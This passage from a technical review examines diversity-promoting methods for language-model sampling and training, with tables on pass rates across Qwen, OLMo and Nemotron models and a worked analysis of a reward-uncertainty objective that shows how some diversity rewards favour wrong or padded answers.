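| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The two candidates tie at the third pick, and the poor one wins afterwards. The schedule only delays poor candidates, whereas a minimum quality of 0.5 would exclude this one every time. Choraria and colleagues tried schedules that started at 0.7 or 0.5 and ended at 0.1. With the schedule that started at 0.5, the poor candidate would win every pick after the first. In practice, distances also shrink as the program chooses more openings, which may delay the point at which the poor candidate starts to win.

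This schedule raises diversity pressure over time, while *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* lowers it during training. Both can make sense, because a program choosing a set of answers can take more risks once it has a good one, but a model in training has to find alternatives before it settles on the best.

There is little direct evidence that either kind of schedule beats a fixed weight. Choraria and colleagues chose their rule after a trial on one model. One of the alternatives they describe keeps the weight constant, but it measures distance only by shared tokens, while the scheduled rule also compares the probabilities of possible next tokens where the openings diverge. Even if the scheduled rule did clearly better, that would not show that the schedule was responsible. The swarm experiment has the same weakness. A clean test would keep the distance measure and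 any gate the same and change only whether the weight is fixed or scheduled.

### How much variety the model already has

There is better evidence that the right amount of exploration depends on the model. Choraria and colleagues compared 16 independent attempts at each problem with a method that keeps six openings and uses the remaining attempts to improve them. When an attempt fails, the method returns to points where the model's predictions were uncertain and tries other continuations. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct.

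| Model | Independent attempts | Six openings, then improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruction-following | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-following | 68.0% | 81.5% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, instruction-following | 49.9% | 64.4% |

The researchers conclude that base models need breadth, while instruction-following models, whose attempts are more alike, gain from improving a few of them. Two of the three base models fit this conclusion well, but the OLMo base model gained from narrowing. The instruction-following Nemotron model's gain is hard to interpret because the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer.

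Much of the base models' variety came from wrong answers, especially for Nemotron.

Their theory shows how to divide a fixed number of attempts between looking for approaches and repeating the best one. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and an attempt with the best approach succeeds 30% of the time. Sixteen ordinary attempts all fail 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Five attempts with the best approach all fail 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but four all fail 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Exploration can therefore use at most 11 of the 16 attempts if the remaining attempts are to do better than 16 ordinary ones.

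If the model uses the best approach in 20% of its attempts, it needs 11 attempts to have a 90% chance of finding it, so the plan is barely possible. If it uses that approach in only 10% of its attempts, it needs 22, so independent attempts are the better choice. The calculation assumes that the program can recognise the best approach. It also leaves out any problems solved while exploring and the remaining 10% risk of missing the approach.

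### Variety as a response to an unknown reward

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* derives the amount of variety from the goal instead of setting it by hand. The designer lists the reward functions that might be the true one and gives each a probability. The model writes *n* answers, and each possible reward function scores the whole set by its best answer:

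objective = average over possible rewards of max(R(answer 1), …, R(answer n))

A second kind of answer raises this score only if some possible reward function prefers it. If each reward function accepts a different single answer, the best policy gives answer *i* with probability

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) × αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / [α₁^(−1/(n−1)) + … + αₖ^(−1/(n−1))]

Here the reward functions are numbered from most to least likely, αᵢ is the probability that reward function *i* is the true one, and *k* is the largest number of reward functions for which every pᵢ is positive.

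Suppose a user who asks for a poem wants a sonnet with probability 0.7 and a limerick with probability 0.3, and any poem in the wanted form will do. If the model writes two poems, the formula gives 70% sonnets and 30% limericks. If it writes eight, the split is 53% to 47%, because a set of eight is very likely to contain a sonnet already and another adds little. The right amount of variety depends on how uncertain the goal is and how many answers the user will see.

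The question of Einstein's birthday has only one right answer, so *k* is 1, the fraction disappears, and the model should give the correct date every time. Multiplying quality by diversity gives different results, as the table shows for sets of eight answers to such a question. In the second column, each correct answer earns the share of the other seven that differ from it, and wrong answers earn nothing. The last column uses a smoother version of the maximum, which the researchers also tried.

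| Correct answers out of 8 | Quality × diversity | Best answer | Smoother version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.28 |

Multiplying correctness by diversity gives the highest score to a set of answers that is half wrong. Actual training may do less harm than this suggests, because standard methods treat the diversity score as a fixed number when they update the model. A correct answer therefore never gets a lower reward than a wrong one.

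The best-answer rule barely penalises mistakes once one answer is right. A model that is right half the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, so its average score is already 0.996. Being right every time would still score highest, but the rule gives the model little incentive to improve that far. The smoother version gives it a stronger incentive.

A question can also have one right answer that the designer doesn't know. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight automatic judges. Depending on the setup, six, three or only one of the judges had the right answer. Their method handled bad judges better than ordinary training did. It also beat two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that subtracted a penalty when the judges disagreed.

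In theory, asking for variety can hurt a user who reads only one answer. Suppose six of eight judges have the right answer and the other two each expect a different wrong one. For sets of eight answers, the formula assigns a probability of 44% to the right answer and 28% to each wrong one. This spreads the set across all three answers, but a user who reads only one would do better with the majority's choice. Training may not produce these probabilities if the wrong answers follow no pattern that the model can learn.

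The designer also has to choose the possible rewards, and a poor choice can bring degenerate variation back. In another experiment, four reward functions each accepted correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the new method covered all four ranges without losing accuracy. The researchers wanted long answers because they can explain more, and the longest range began at 4,000 characters. Their example of a long answer takes 4,245 characters to do a one-line calculation with complex numbers, which their short example solves in 196. The long answer repeats the same working several times and fills the rest with general remarks about imaginary numbers.
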